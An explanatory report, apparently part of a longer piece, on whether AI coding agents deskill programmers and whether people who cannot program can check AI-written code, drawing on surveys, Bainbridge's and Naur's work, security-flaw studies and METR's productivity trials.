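# Does AI coding assistance deskill programmers, and can people who cannot program check AI-written code?

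## Writing code, checking code and the kinds of skill loss

AI coding assistance is the use of AI systems to write, change, explain and test computer programs. Programs are written in formal languages such as Python or JavaScript, and for most of the history of computing, anyone who wanted a program had to learn such a language or hire somebody who had. In July 2021 OpenAI published Codex, which *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) credits as the first language model to produce correct Python functions from descriptions in ordinary English. Five years later, most professionals work with its successors, AI coding agents, which plan, write, run and change code over many steps from a written instruction. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a report from JetBrains, which sells programming tools, draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026,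 90% of them used such agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

People disagree about whether AI coding assistance deskills programmers, and about whether someone who never learned to program can check AI-written code. A common argument is that checking code takes programming skill, and that people who let an AI write their code will either fail to gain that skill or lose it. People often cite evidence for one part of this argument as support for another, partly because "programming" covers several abilities and "deskilling" covers several kinds of change.

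### A discount rule, from instruction to merged change

Suppose the owner of a web shop wants a new rule: 10% off orders of $100 or more. The shop's program sits in a repository, a shared store of files with a record of every change, and somewhere in it a few lines add up the customer's basket. A programmer working by hand would find the place and write something like this:

```
total = subtotal
if subtotal > 100:
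    total = subtotal * 0.90
```

The code looks right but has a fault. The owner said "$100 or more", but the code uses `>`, which means "more than", so a customer who spends exactly $100 pays full price. The correct sign is `>=`.

How much of this an AI does depends on the tool. Code completion, which GitHub Copilot made popular from 2021, suggests the rest of a line or block while the programmer types; he still chooses where the code goes and accepts or rejects each suggestion. With a chat assistant, he describes the rule in ordinary language and gets code back. From 2023, editors such as Cursor included the chat, so he could review a proposed change and apply it directly. Michels and colleagues date the move to agents, which find the right file by themselves, to 2024 and 2025.

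Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers hand tasks from their own projects to agents, and the stages they recorded fit the discount rule well. The developer begins with a plan. One participant would write down the situation, the success criteria and the things to watch out for; for the shop, that might mean stating the $100 threshold and forbidding any change to the payment code. The agent then searches the repository, edits the lines, runs the program and responds to error messages. The developer monitors this or just waits. (One participant mentioned YouTube.)

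The developer then reviews the change. He can read the changed lines, try the shop in a browser, or run the test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. One test might check that a $120 basket costs $108, and another that a $50 basket costs $50. The faulty code passes both. Only a test at exactly $100 catches the mistake, and somebody has to think of writing it. If the developer spots the wrong sign, he can tell the agent to correct it or change the one character himself. Participants did both, and one said he made the fix himself because it was faster.

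In most teams, the developer or the agent must then open a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines the change adds and removes. A colleague or an AI reviewer examines it, a step called code review. If the reviewer approves, the team merges the change into the main version of the program, and customers get their discount from the next release on.

### The abilities inside "can program"

At least six abilities went into that change, and the shop owner has some of them.

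The first skill is specifying, which means stating what a program must do so that someone can check the program against that statement. The owner's sentence leaves open whether shipping counts toward the $100 and whether a customer can add a coupon. It also leaves out refunds. If a customer buys $120 of goods, pays $108 and then returns a $70 item, she keeps $50 of goods that would not have earned the discount, and the shop needs a policy for that. An experienced shop manager who can't read code may see the refund problem at once. That takes domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject a program serves, and a good programmer who has never worked in retail can lack it.

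Specifying what a program should do is hard, though. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) treats it as a bottleneck separate from the rest of programming. It describes students who got stuck when an AI returned the wrong program and only reworded the prompt when they needed to add detail. An owner who responds to a wrong total by typing "please make the discount work properly" is making the same mistake.

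Writing means turning the rule into instructions the computer accepts. Reading means working out what existing instructions do. Its most basic form is tracing, or following a value through the code line by line. If the value is 100, the comparison in the lines above fails and the discount isn't applied. Debugging starts with a problem, such as a customer's complaint about her bill, and works back to the cause, which may be in a different file. Testing means choosing inputs likely to expose a fault, such as $99.99, $100 and $100.01, which a careful owner could choose from the written rule alone. Designing means deciding where to put the rule. If the website and the phone app calculate totals separately and the discount is added to only one, the shop will quote two prices. An engineer may see that danger without knowing the programming language used for either.

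Researchers who study how people learn to program have long found that some people can write code but struggle to debug or read it. In *Debugging* (2008), Fitzgerald and colleagues gave 21 students at seven colleges and universities one programming task and one debugging task. The students found 70% of the bugs between them. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but some good programmers could not debug. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) cites earlier work in which many learners who had completed a programming course still struggled to trace or explain code.

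These abilities still depend on one another. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) reports a general pattern in that research, in which students learn to trace code first, then to explain its purpose, then to write it. *A theory of instruction for introductory programming skills*, by Xie, Loksa and colleagues, proposes a finer sequence that puts some writing before some reading. In it, novices learn to trace, then to write correct syntax, then to understand reusable patterns of code, and then to write with those patterns. Tracing exercises can also improve students' code writing, even when the students already trace well, according to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024).

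Because the agent takes over writing, the question that matters for the argument about AI is whether writing code helps people read it. Evidence that reading practice helps writing doesn't show whether a person who stops writing will read worse. Nearly all of this work also concerns students doing short exercises, whose situation is very different from that of an engineer with ten years' experience on one large program.

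### Vibe coding and non-programmers

Some people use AI-written code without reading it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this practice "vibe coding" in February 2025, in a post about giving in to the "vibes" until you "forget that the code even exists". A month later the programmer Simon Willison wrote that a person who has reviewed, tested and understood all the code is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line. Michels and colleagues adopt this distinction.

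Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found that they differ on how much review vibe coding involves. Under their minimum definition, a developer states intent in natural language while a model writes and revises the code. Under a stricter definition, the developer also reads little or none of the code and accepts it mainly on how it behaves. The stricter definition is the useful one for questions about checking code. Studies that use the looser one may count people who read every line as vibe coders, so anyone comparing studies has to look at which definition each uses.

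Vibe coding is a way of working that experts also use. Michels and colleagues describe the developer Peter Steinberger running about a hundred agents at once on a single program without stopping to read what they wrote. He could read it if he chose, unlike a non-programmer, who can neither write nor read code. Browser-based app builders such as Lovable and Replit let the shop owner produce a whole working shop from a description. She can then fill a basket with $120 of goods, see $108 at the checkout and approve the program. She will find the fault if she thinks to try $100, but testing more baskets will not reveal a hidden defect, which is one that does not show in ordinary use.

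Neither a first-year computing student nor an analyst who took a course years ago is a non-programmer in this sense. Much of the research on "novices" has studied people like these, so applying its results to the shop owner requires some extrapolation.

### How programmers say their work has changed

The best evidence on how the same people's work shifted over time comes from *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026). In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers who used AI assistants. The first survey had 158 respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. The engineers said whether AI led them to spend more or less time on each of six tasks. For writing code, 80% reported less time in the first survey and 82% in the second, when only 2% reported more. Reviewing was the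 only task with an average above "about the same", and only slightly, at 3.15 on a five-point scale in the second survey.

No single task's rating changed by a statistically significant amount over the six months, but the difference between two groups of tasks did. Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average rating for designing, writing and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. Among 88 matched respondents, this difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points.

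They had expected a larger rise in review and testing. They attribute the smaller rise to engineers doing a good deal of checking that they would not call review or testing, such as glancing at a suggestion and discarding it. Based on the written answers, they propose a new category, "supervisory engineering work", which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. In the discount rule example, this includes the plan, reading the changed lines and fixing the sign. They offer the category as an idea for others to test.

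These are self-reports, and engineers may misjudge how they spend their time. The sample did not include people who had given up on AI tools, 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, and both surveys predate the agents that most developers now use. One analysis of logged activity did find a similar pattern. Vella and Blincoe cite a study of open-source projects by Xu and colleagues, in which core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot arrived but wrote 19% less original code.

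*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports a newer, smaller survey of 48 AI users, most of them software engineers. Between June and September 2026, they rated 26 statements about programming twice, once for work with AI and once for work without it. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I use a debugger to step through code line by line" fell from 3.92 without AI to 2.69 with it, and ratings for control over design fell from 4.54 to 3.38. Respondents also reported that with AI they less often broke problems into parts or reviewed other developers' pull requests, and more often lost track of what a piece of code was supposed to do. But their ratings for finding and fixing bugs and for writing large blocks of original code from scratch hardly changed.

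That last result is hard to reconcile with Vella and Blincoe's 82%. The surveys' wording may explain the difference. A person who directs an agent through a new module can spend far less time typing and still agree that "I write" large blocks of code. Neither survey tested this explanation, so neither number is yet a safe measure of how much hands-on practice programmers still get.

The topics developers discuss are another clue, though a rough one. Park and colleagues also collected Reddit discussions of coding agents, choosing threads rich in detail about supervision. In a first batch of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages, including 366 about review and 40 about fixing the code by hand. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question on trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and no other answer drew more than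 17%.

### Three meanings of deskilling

Programmers who spend less time on a task have not necessarily lost skill at it. People who say that AI deskills programmers may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

One kind is a failure of skill formation, in which a person never gains an ability rather than losing one they had. A junior developer joins the shop, gets an agent to add the discount rule in her first week, and after two years of similar weeks still cannot trace a comparison. To show that AI caused this, a researcher has to compare learners like her with similar learners who worked without AI, preferably assigned to the two groups at random, and test everyone with the AI switched off. The test must also measure the skill in question, since a low score in writing code is weak evidence of how well someone reads it.

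Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The shop's senior developer could find a billing fault unaided in 2022 and cannot now. To measure decay, a researcher needs at least two measurements, both without AI, plus a comparison with people who kept practicing, because scores also change with new duties and harder test material. Self-reports are not enough. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may be unaware of how far their own skills have decayed and tend to play it down. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes decay as the most visible kind of harm, since performance drops on assessments that used to show competence. But that drop is visible only if someone ran the earlier assessment, and the junior developer has no earlier score for comparison.

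Even a before-and-after measurement can mislead. Budzyń and colleagues found that after clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors' detection of growths in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts critics' objections that the patients before and after differed and that only nineteen doctors took part.

Finally, the job itself may come to need less skill. If agents get comparisons right and AI reviewers catch the exceptions, the shop can employ someone who cannot read `>=`, even though nobody's ability has changed. Testing this requires evidence about what employers ask for and pay for, and whether people without the skill deliver equally sound work. Surveys of what programmers do cannot provide that evidence. Mali and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own data, noting that programmers break problems down less often with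 AI but that nobody knows whether the skill still matters for directing one. Expert opinion cannot settle the question either, though it does suggest that "less skill" may be the wrong description. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) reports on two roundtables of academics and industry practitioners and predicts that the defining human skill will be judging whether a specification, itself perhaps AI-written, captures what people want.

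The senior developer's ability to write code could therefore decline without harming the shop, provided that he no longer needs to write it and can still read it as well as he did. If he has to write code regularly to stay good at reading it, the shop loses his ability to check code as well as his ability to write it.

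## The argument that supervising AI takes programming fundamentals

Whether the shop loses its ability to check code when its senior developer stops writing it depends on several claims that people rarely separate. Set out one by one, the argument is this:

1. AI-written code contains errors that matter.
2. People must catch some of those errors.
3. Catching them takes an understanding of code.
4. People gain that understanding by writing and debugging code, and they keep it the same way.
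5. AI assistance removes this practice.

People conclude from this argument that using AI erodes the skill needed to supervise it, and that someone who never had that skill, such as the shop owner, cannot supervise AI at all. The conclusion about the owner depends only on premises 1 to 3, while the conclusion about programmers depends on all five. If reviewing code all day turned out to keep programmers' skills sharp, the worry about the senior developer would go away, but the conclusion about the owner would be unaffected.

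### How often AI-written code is wrong

Premise 1 is true as of late 2026. In October, the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for what goes into it, would merge AI-written changes. In November, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

Less than half of the code may have been broken, since a maintainer may turn down a working change that duplicates something the program already has. Test designers also usually pick tasks hard enough to separate one model from another, so code for an ordinary discount rule may well be accepted far more often.

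Security weaknesses are a narrower measure, but an important one. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 tasks from a benchmark built around known kinds of weakness, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Two automatic scanners then checked the code. Opus 4.8 did best on first drafts, with no flagged weakness in 54.4% of them, and Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 30.6%. The models then tried to repair their own code using warnings and advice. In the best set-up, 75.4% of the repaired programs had no flagged weakness, but across all the set-ups, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a kind of weakness that the draft didn't have.

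Those tasks make mistakes likely, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday code. For everyday code, Surikov cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files from public repositories, each with a sign of AI authorship. Scanners found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files. The true figure could be higher or lower, because scanners flag some harmless code and miss most logic errors. Neither of Surikov's scanners checks for a `>` that should be `>=`, for example. The files were also written with earlier AI tools than today's.

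Premise 1 requires that errors in AI-written code be common and serious enough to be worth catching, and these figures show that they are. The figures don't compare AI with people, who also write insecure code, but the premise doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Plant operators and the theory of a program

The rest of the argument is older than AI coding. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out much of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She considered the operator who stays in the control room after a computer takes over the plant. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching the computer and stepping in when it fails.

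An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand makes few adjustments, and the plant settles smoothly at the new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may be a beginner again when he has to take over. He will probably have to do so when something unusual has gone wrong and he needs more skill than normal.

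Bainbridge thought the same was true of knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They mostly forget what they are taught in a classroom without practice. She reported a concern that the operators of her day, who had once run plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have. Applied to programmers, this argument is nearly the whole case for premises 4 and 5. But she had no measurements of any later generation of operators.

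The paper also implies that keeping supervisors in practice isn't enough, because even skilled people make poor monitors. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. She added that if the computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, which she called "an impossible task".

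Code is easier to check than a running industrial plant because it doesn't change while someone examines it. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on forty lines, run them, and come back the next day. But he may not take that time when an agent gives him ten changes in a morning.

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely step in, may need the most spending on training.

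The argument's other source is the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he wrote that the main aim of programming is for the programmers to build a theory of how the running program solves the problem at hand, and that the program itself is secondary. By a theory he meant the understanding that lets someone explain a program and change it sensibly. In the shop, it would include knowing that the website and the phone app calculate totals separately, and why somebody chose to do it that way. Naur wrote that the program dies when the team that holds the theory breaks up, although it may go on running and producing useful results. This shows when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program only by rebuilding the theory.

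People often cite Bainbridge and Naur together, but they describe different losses. Bainbridge describes operators losing a general skill, while Naur describes the loss of knowledge about one particular program, which even a good programmer can lack. Ginac's *Epistemological Debt* (2026) gives the example of a programmer with twenty years of experience who joined a project last month and so has no theory of it. In Premise 3, "an understanding of code" could mean either the general skill or knowledge of a particular program.

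Ginac also gives an invented case in which an engineer is still skilled but no longer understands her program. She built the part of a payment service that stops it from charging a customer twice. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes, and every test passes. One of the changes moves the point at which the program labels each payment, so a repeated attempt now gets a new label and looks like a new payment. Customers start being charged twice. She looks first at the check she designed, finds it working as intended, and doesn't know where to look next. Studying programming fundamentals would not have helped her, because she needed to work through that change closely enough to see how it affected her check. Ginac argues that approving a change doesn't require this.

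### Programmers who make the argument now

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff, describes a "paradox of supervision", in which "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse". Many people now use this phrase for the problem. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

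One engineer worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. Another said that when Claude leads people directly to the cause of a bug, they miss the understanding of the whole system that they would have gained by hunting for it themselves and reading a lot of documentation and code unrelated to the bug.

These are volunteers' impressions, and nobody tested their skills. Anthropic notes that answers weren't anonymous and that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of its product, which makes their worries somewhat more believable than their praise. Some colleagues disagreed. One was sure their skills were fading but didn't mind, since they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another objected that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will one day return to how it was.

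In *Agentic Coding is a Trap*, an essay that circulated widely among programmers, the developer Lars Faye (2026) argues that relying fully on agents erodes the critical thinking and debugging skills needed to supervise them. He accepts that senior engineers have always grown rusty after moving into management. But they had decades of practice, and agents now put people without that experience in the same supervisory position. Faye thinks reviewing code is at most half of how a junior developer learns. That fraction seems to be a rule of thumb, and the whole dispute about premise 4 depends on the true figure.

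The software engineer Addy Osmani agrees about where judgment comes from but is more hopeful. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) credits his own judgment to thousands of small "reps", such as tracking down failures, reviewing other people's code and living with designs that looked good until real use exposed their flaws. An agent can finish a task without giving anyone this practice, especially when nothing goes wrong and nobody has to ask why. For someone three years into a career, he writes, "plausible code may arrive faster than your ability to judge it". He advises forming a hypothesis before prompting, predicting what might fail, reading the changed lines, asking the agent to explain, and sometimes doing the job by hand. If this works, programmers who use AI can still get the practice it takes away by default.

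Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, defends a stronger form of premise 3 in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). He argues that a person needs to understand a system better when working with AI than without it. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand without understanding it will get stuck, and so realize that he doesn't understand it. A reviewer gets no such signal, because the AI's change has already passed the tests, and he can approve it while sincerely but wrongly believing that he has followed it.

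Spinellis supports this with findings from general psychology. People with little competence tend to overrate themselves, and people think they can explain how a sewing machine or a photocopier works until they have to. People also accept bad advice from automated systems. He adds that language models produce likely-looking text, so their mistakes look more correct than a human's. These points are plausible, but the experiments he cites did not test programmers reviewing AI-written code.

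In *Stack Underflow*, published in The New Atlantis, Jarett Malouf (2026), a software engineer at a large technology company, describes taking a coding test half for fun after more than ten years in the field. He could have explained the solution, or even taught it, but he couldn't write it, and he gave up. He asks how he can manage AI at a job he is forgetting how to do.

His story is good evidence for a narrower claim than the one he makes. He lost the ability to write a particular structure in Java from memory, but he says the "high-level architectural know-how was still there", and the test didn't ask him to find a fault in someone else's code. He also concedes that AI-generated code seems likely to improve fast enough to make mass deskilling "a non-issue".

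### Compilers and the case for checking less

Programmers have stopped reading a layer of code before. Compilers translate the code people write into the instructions a processor runs. When FORTRAN, an early high-level language, came out in the 1950s, many programmers distrusted it and thought they could write better machine-level code themselves. Hardly anyone now looks at what a compiler produces, and programs are no worse for it. *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, an essay on the programmer Vivek Haldar's website, argues that a good abstraction lets people forget the details beneath it. Nobody can keep in mind how an app, its compiler, its operating system and its processor all work. People need to understand the layer at which they make decisions, and on this view that layer is moving up again, from code to plain English.

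Programmers did lose a skill in the earlier change. One engineer in the Anthropic study pointed out that most programmers no longer deeply understand how a computer's memory works. The loss did little damage because the layer that replaced the skill was dependable.

However, the analogy has a weak point because, as Faye writes, "a higher level of ambiguity is not a higher level of abstraction". A compiler's input is a language with precise rules, which determine what the machine instructions for `subtotal >= 100` must do. If they do something else, the compiler has a bug that anyone can demonstrate and its makers can fix for every user at once. "10% off orders of $100 or more" has no such definition, so an agent can follow it exactly and still get refunds wrong.

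Agents' results also vary from one run to the next. Surikov ran every task ten times in each set-up and graded the repaired code as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. On average, a task's most common grade accounted for only about 81% of its runs.

People who like the analogy can reply that it requires only enough reliability, not a formal language. The shop owner has always given her instructions in English. Before agents, she gave them to a programmer. She never read his code, and she trusted him because his earlier work had held up. An engineer in the Anthropic study compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which the engineer first used only on unfamiliar routes and now follows on the daily commute, even though there is no formal definition of a correct route.

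This reply is largely right. When an instruction is ambiguous, someone who knows the shop has to find out what the owner wants and confirm that she got it, but this doesn't mean anyone has to read code. Whether agents are reliable enough is still a question, and the answer depends on the program. A driver who takes a wrong turn notices it and loses a few minutes, while a weakness in a payment system may go unnoticed for a year and cost a great deal.

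Programmers could lose much of their skill at checking code while software got safer, as long as the models improved faster than the people declined. Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 100 changes seriously wrong and a skilled reviewer misses a quarter of those, so five reach customers. If the reviewer loses skill and misses half, ten do. But if a better model gets only 4 in 100 wrong, four reach customers even with no reviewer. This calculation treats all faults as equal, but the few that a very good model still makes may be the hardest to see and the most damaging.

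The people selling the tools expect the models to improve quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*). A month later Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, predicting that by the end of the year everyone would code and the title of software engineer would start to disappear. The score of 49.1% in November suggests that models are still much less reliable than a compiler on hard changes, but it is much weaker evidence about easy ones.

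Haldar's site doesn't claim that agents have reached that point in general, but *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* says people can already treat code as disposable for some kinds of app, by keeping the specification and regenerating the program when they need it. For other apps, the essay draws a different conclusion from Bainbridge than the usual one. It argues that if people are bad at monitoring a system that almost always works, the problem is automation that is nearly good enough, and improving the automation would be a more lasting solution than training the monitors better. That may be right, but it is little help to a team that has to approve a change now.

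Another objection is that checking code can be much easier than writing it. It takes hours to build a checkout page and seconds to see that a $100 basket costs $90. The Anthropic staff chose tasks on this basis, and one called Claude "absolutely amazing" wherever validation takes little effort compared with creation. Still, more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. And while a wrong total is obvious at once, looking for a hidden defect may take longer than writing the code did.

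A reply to Faye, *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026), proposes moving the knowledge from the supervisor's head into tests, automatic checks and a written log of past mistakes. A test keeps working after everyone has forgotten why it exists, but Naur would doubt that a log can hold the theory of a program.

### What would refute the other premises

The claim that people must catch some of the errors (premise 2) would be false if teams that relied only on tests and AI reviewers had as few serious faults in live use as similar teams with human reviewers. The report covers the evidence on AI reviewers later. As a universal claim, the premise is already false. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, rejects the idea that AI has made programmers' understanding unnecessary, yet he lists cases where nobody needs to read the code, including quick trials of an idea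 and software made for private use. Nolan reports that people with no programming background have used Claude Code to monitor tomato plants, where a mistake does little harm, but also to file their taxes. The premise holds where failure does serious harm, and most of the dispute is about those cases.

A researcher could test the claim that catching errors takes an understanding of code (premise 3) by giving programmers and non-programmers the same mix of sound and faulty programs. The premise would be wrong if the non-programmers matched the programmers' miss rate, using tests or any other aid that didn't require them to read code. The researcher would also have to compare false alarm rates, the share of sound programs that each group rejects, because someone could avoid missing any faults by rejecting every program. The mix would need both visible and hidden defects because the results could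 easily differ between them. For example, a shop manager who notices a missing refund rule may have no chance of noticing an SQL injection.

Premise 4 claims that programmers must write code both to gain the skill of finding faults and to keep it, and the two claims need separate tests. The first would be false if people who had learned only by reading and reviewing AI-written code found faults as well as people who had learned by writing code. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests they would not, since developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI did worse at reading and debugging code than those who learned it without AI. The second claim could be tested on experienced programmers who had written almost no code for a year or two. If they still found faults as well as colleagues who had kept writing, Bainbridge's worry about plant operators would not apply to programmers.

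Testing an engineer's knowledge of a particular program takes a different experiment, which Ginac has sketched but not run. The researcher takes the AI away and has the same engineer diagnose failures in code she worked out herself and in code whose changes she only approved. If she does equally well on both, approving changes is enough to keep her knowledge current. If she does worse on the changed code, the researcher tells her to check more carefully. If she then improves, that would mean she had only been inattentive.

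The claim that AI assistance removes practice (premise 5) looks the easiest to check, because logs can record who typed and who debugged. The surveys of programmers' work described earlier all found that people spend less time writing code, but their results differ on how much else has changed. In the Anthropic study, 55% of respondents used Claude for debugging every day, so agents are also taking over some debugging practice. But the engineers whom Amodei described as no longer writing code said they still edit it, and editing may provide some practice.

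Nobody has measured how much practice programmers need to stay good at finding faults, and it can't be determined from logs. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally do a task by hand that they know Claude could do, to stay sharp, and Faye recommends regular breaks from AI tools. If a few hours of practice a month were enough, teams could keep using agents for nearly everything else without losing the skill they need to supervise the agents.

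## How AI changes programmers' productivity

Teams that let agents write their code, and so get less practice at coding, do it to get more done. How much more depends heavily on what is measured, and people who quote a productivity figure often don't say what it measures.

In the discount rule example, time per task runs from the owner's request to the finished change. The amount of code is the number of lines, pull requests or commits (small saved steps in a program's history) added to the repository. Software released is what customers receive. Value to users is whether the discount helped anyone, which logs don't record.

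AI can improve measures of coding time and code output without increasing releases or value. Suppose an agent writes the rule in three minutes instead of an hour, and uses forty lines where three would do. The change then waits nine days for the one colleague who may approve it, and goes out in the same monthly release it would have made anyway. If hardly any customers spend $100, the shop gains almost nothing.

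The best-known early studies measured programmers' speed and output. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had programmers write a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found a 26% rise in completed tasks in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Both results are now dated because they come from the period of code-completion tools.

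### METR's first trial

Neither result is strong evidence about real work on a large program. Writing a basic web server is an unusual job, and it probably resembles much of the model's training data. Counts of finished work can also rise when developers get no more done, because AI may write longer code for the same effect and developers may split a job into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, raised these objections in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) and designed a trial to avoid them.

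Researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source programs. On average, the developers had worked on their programs for five years, and the programs had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. This order matters because it fixed each task before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

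The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked or none, and they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

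Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The trial had so few people that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the other nine. They wrote that many of the supported explanations are specific to this setting, and that the trial doesn't show that AI is useless in other realistic work. The trial also used tools from the first half of 2025, which are far weaker than today's.

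### Feeling faster

This trial is probably still worth citing for the gap between felt and measured speed, but no longer for the slowdown itself. Programmers don't always overrate AI, though people often take the gap as proof that they do. Participants in the web-server experiment underestimated the speedup, guessing 35% against a measured 55.8%. The control group, which didn't use Copilot during the task, also guessed 35%, so the number may reflect Copilot's reputation more than experience with it. The two trials do show that a programmer's impression of his own speed can be badly wrong.

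METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about their work around March 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. METR had expected the value estimates to be lower than the speed estimate, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, and correctly report the time saved, even though the dashboard has little value.

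Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the first trial well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the medians don't describe programmers in general.

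An error of some 40 percentage points about time is one more reason to distrust programmers' own reports of whether their skills have slipped.

### The second trial

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 recruited from a wider range of projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks, which were again randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with AI having no effect on either group's speed.

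METR considers these results unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

A trial will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each, with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

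Other developers refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder. One participant completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Some ran an agent and did unrelated work while it finished, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants told it so. It also believes that its figures understate the gain. The figures are fairly clearly too low, but it is unclear by how much, so the second trial can't establish how much faster developers have become.

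Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) faced a similar obstacle at Microsoft. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, they ruled out a randomized test because taking Copilot away from some engineers would disrupt their work and push them toward other tools. The test would also measure the effect of losing a tool the engineers already relied on. Most evidence on agents therefore comes from observing people who chose to use them.

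### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company put no limit on AI spending. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten months after the order, the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, slightly more than double.

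It is harder to say how much of that increase came from AI. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. On their preferred estimate, AI users produced 1.46 times as many pull requests at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI may have caused it. The finding that AI increased output is more certain than the size of the increase, since estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

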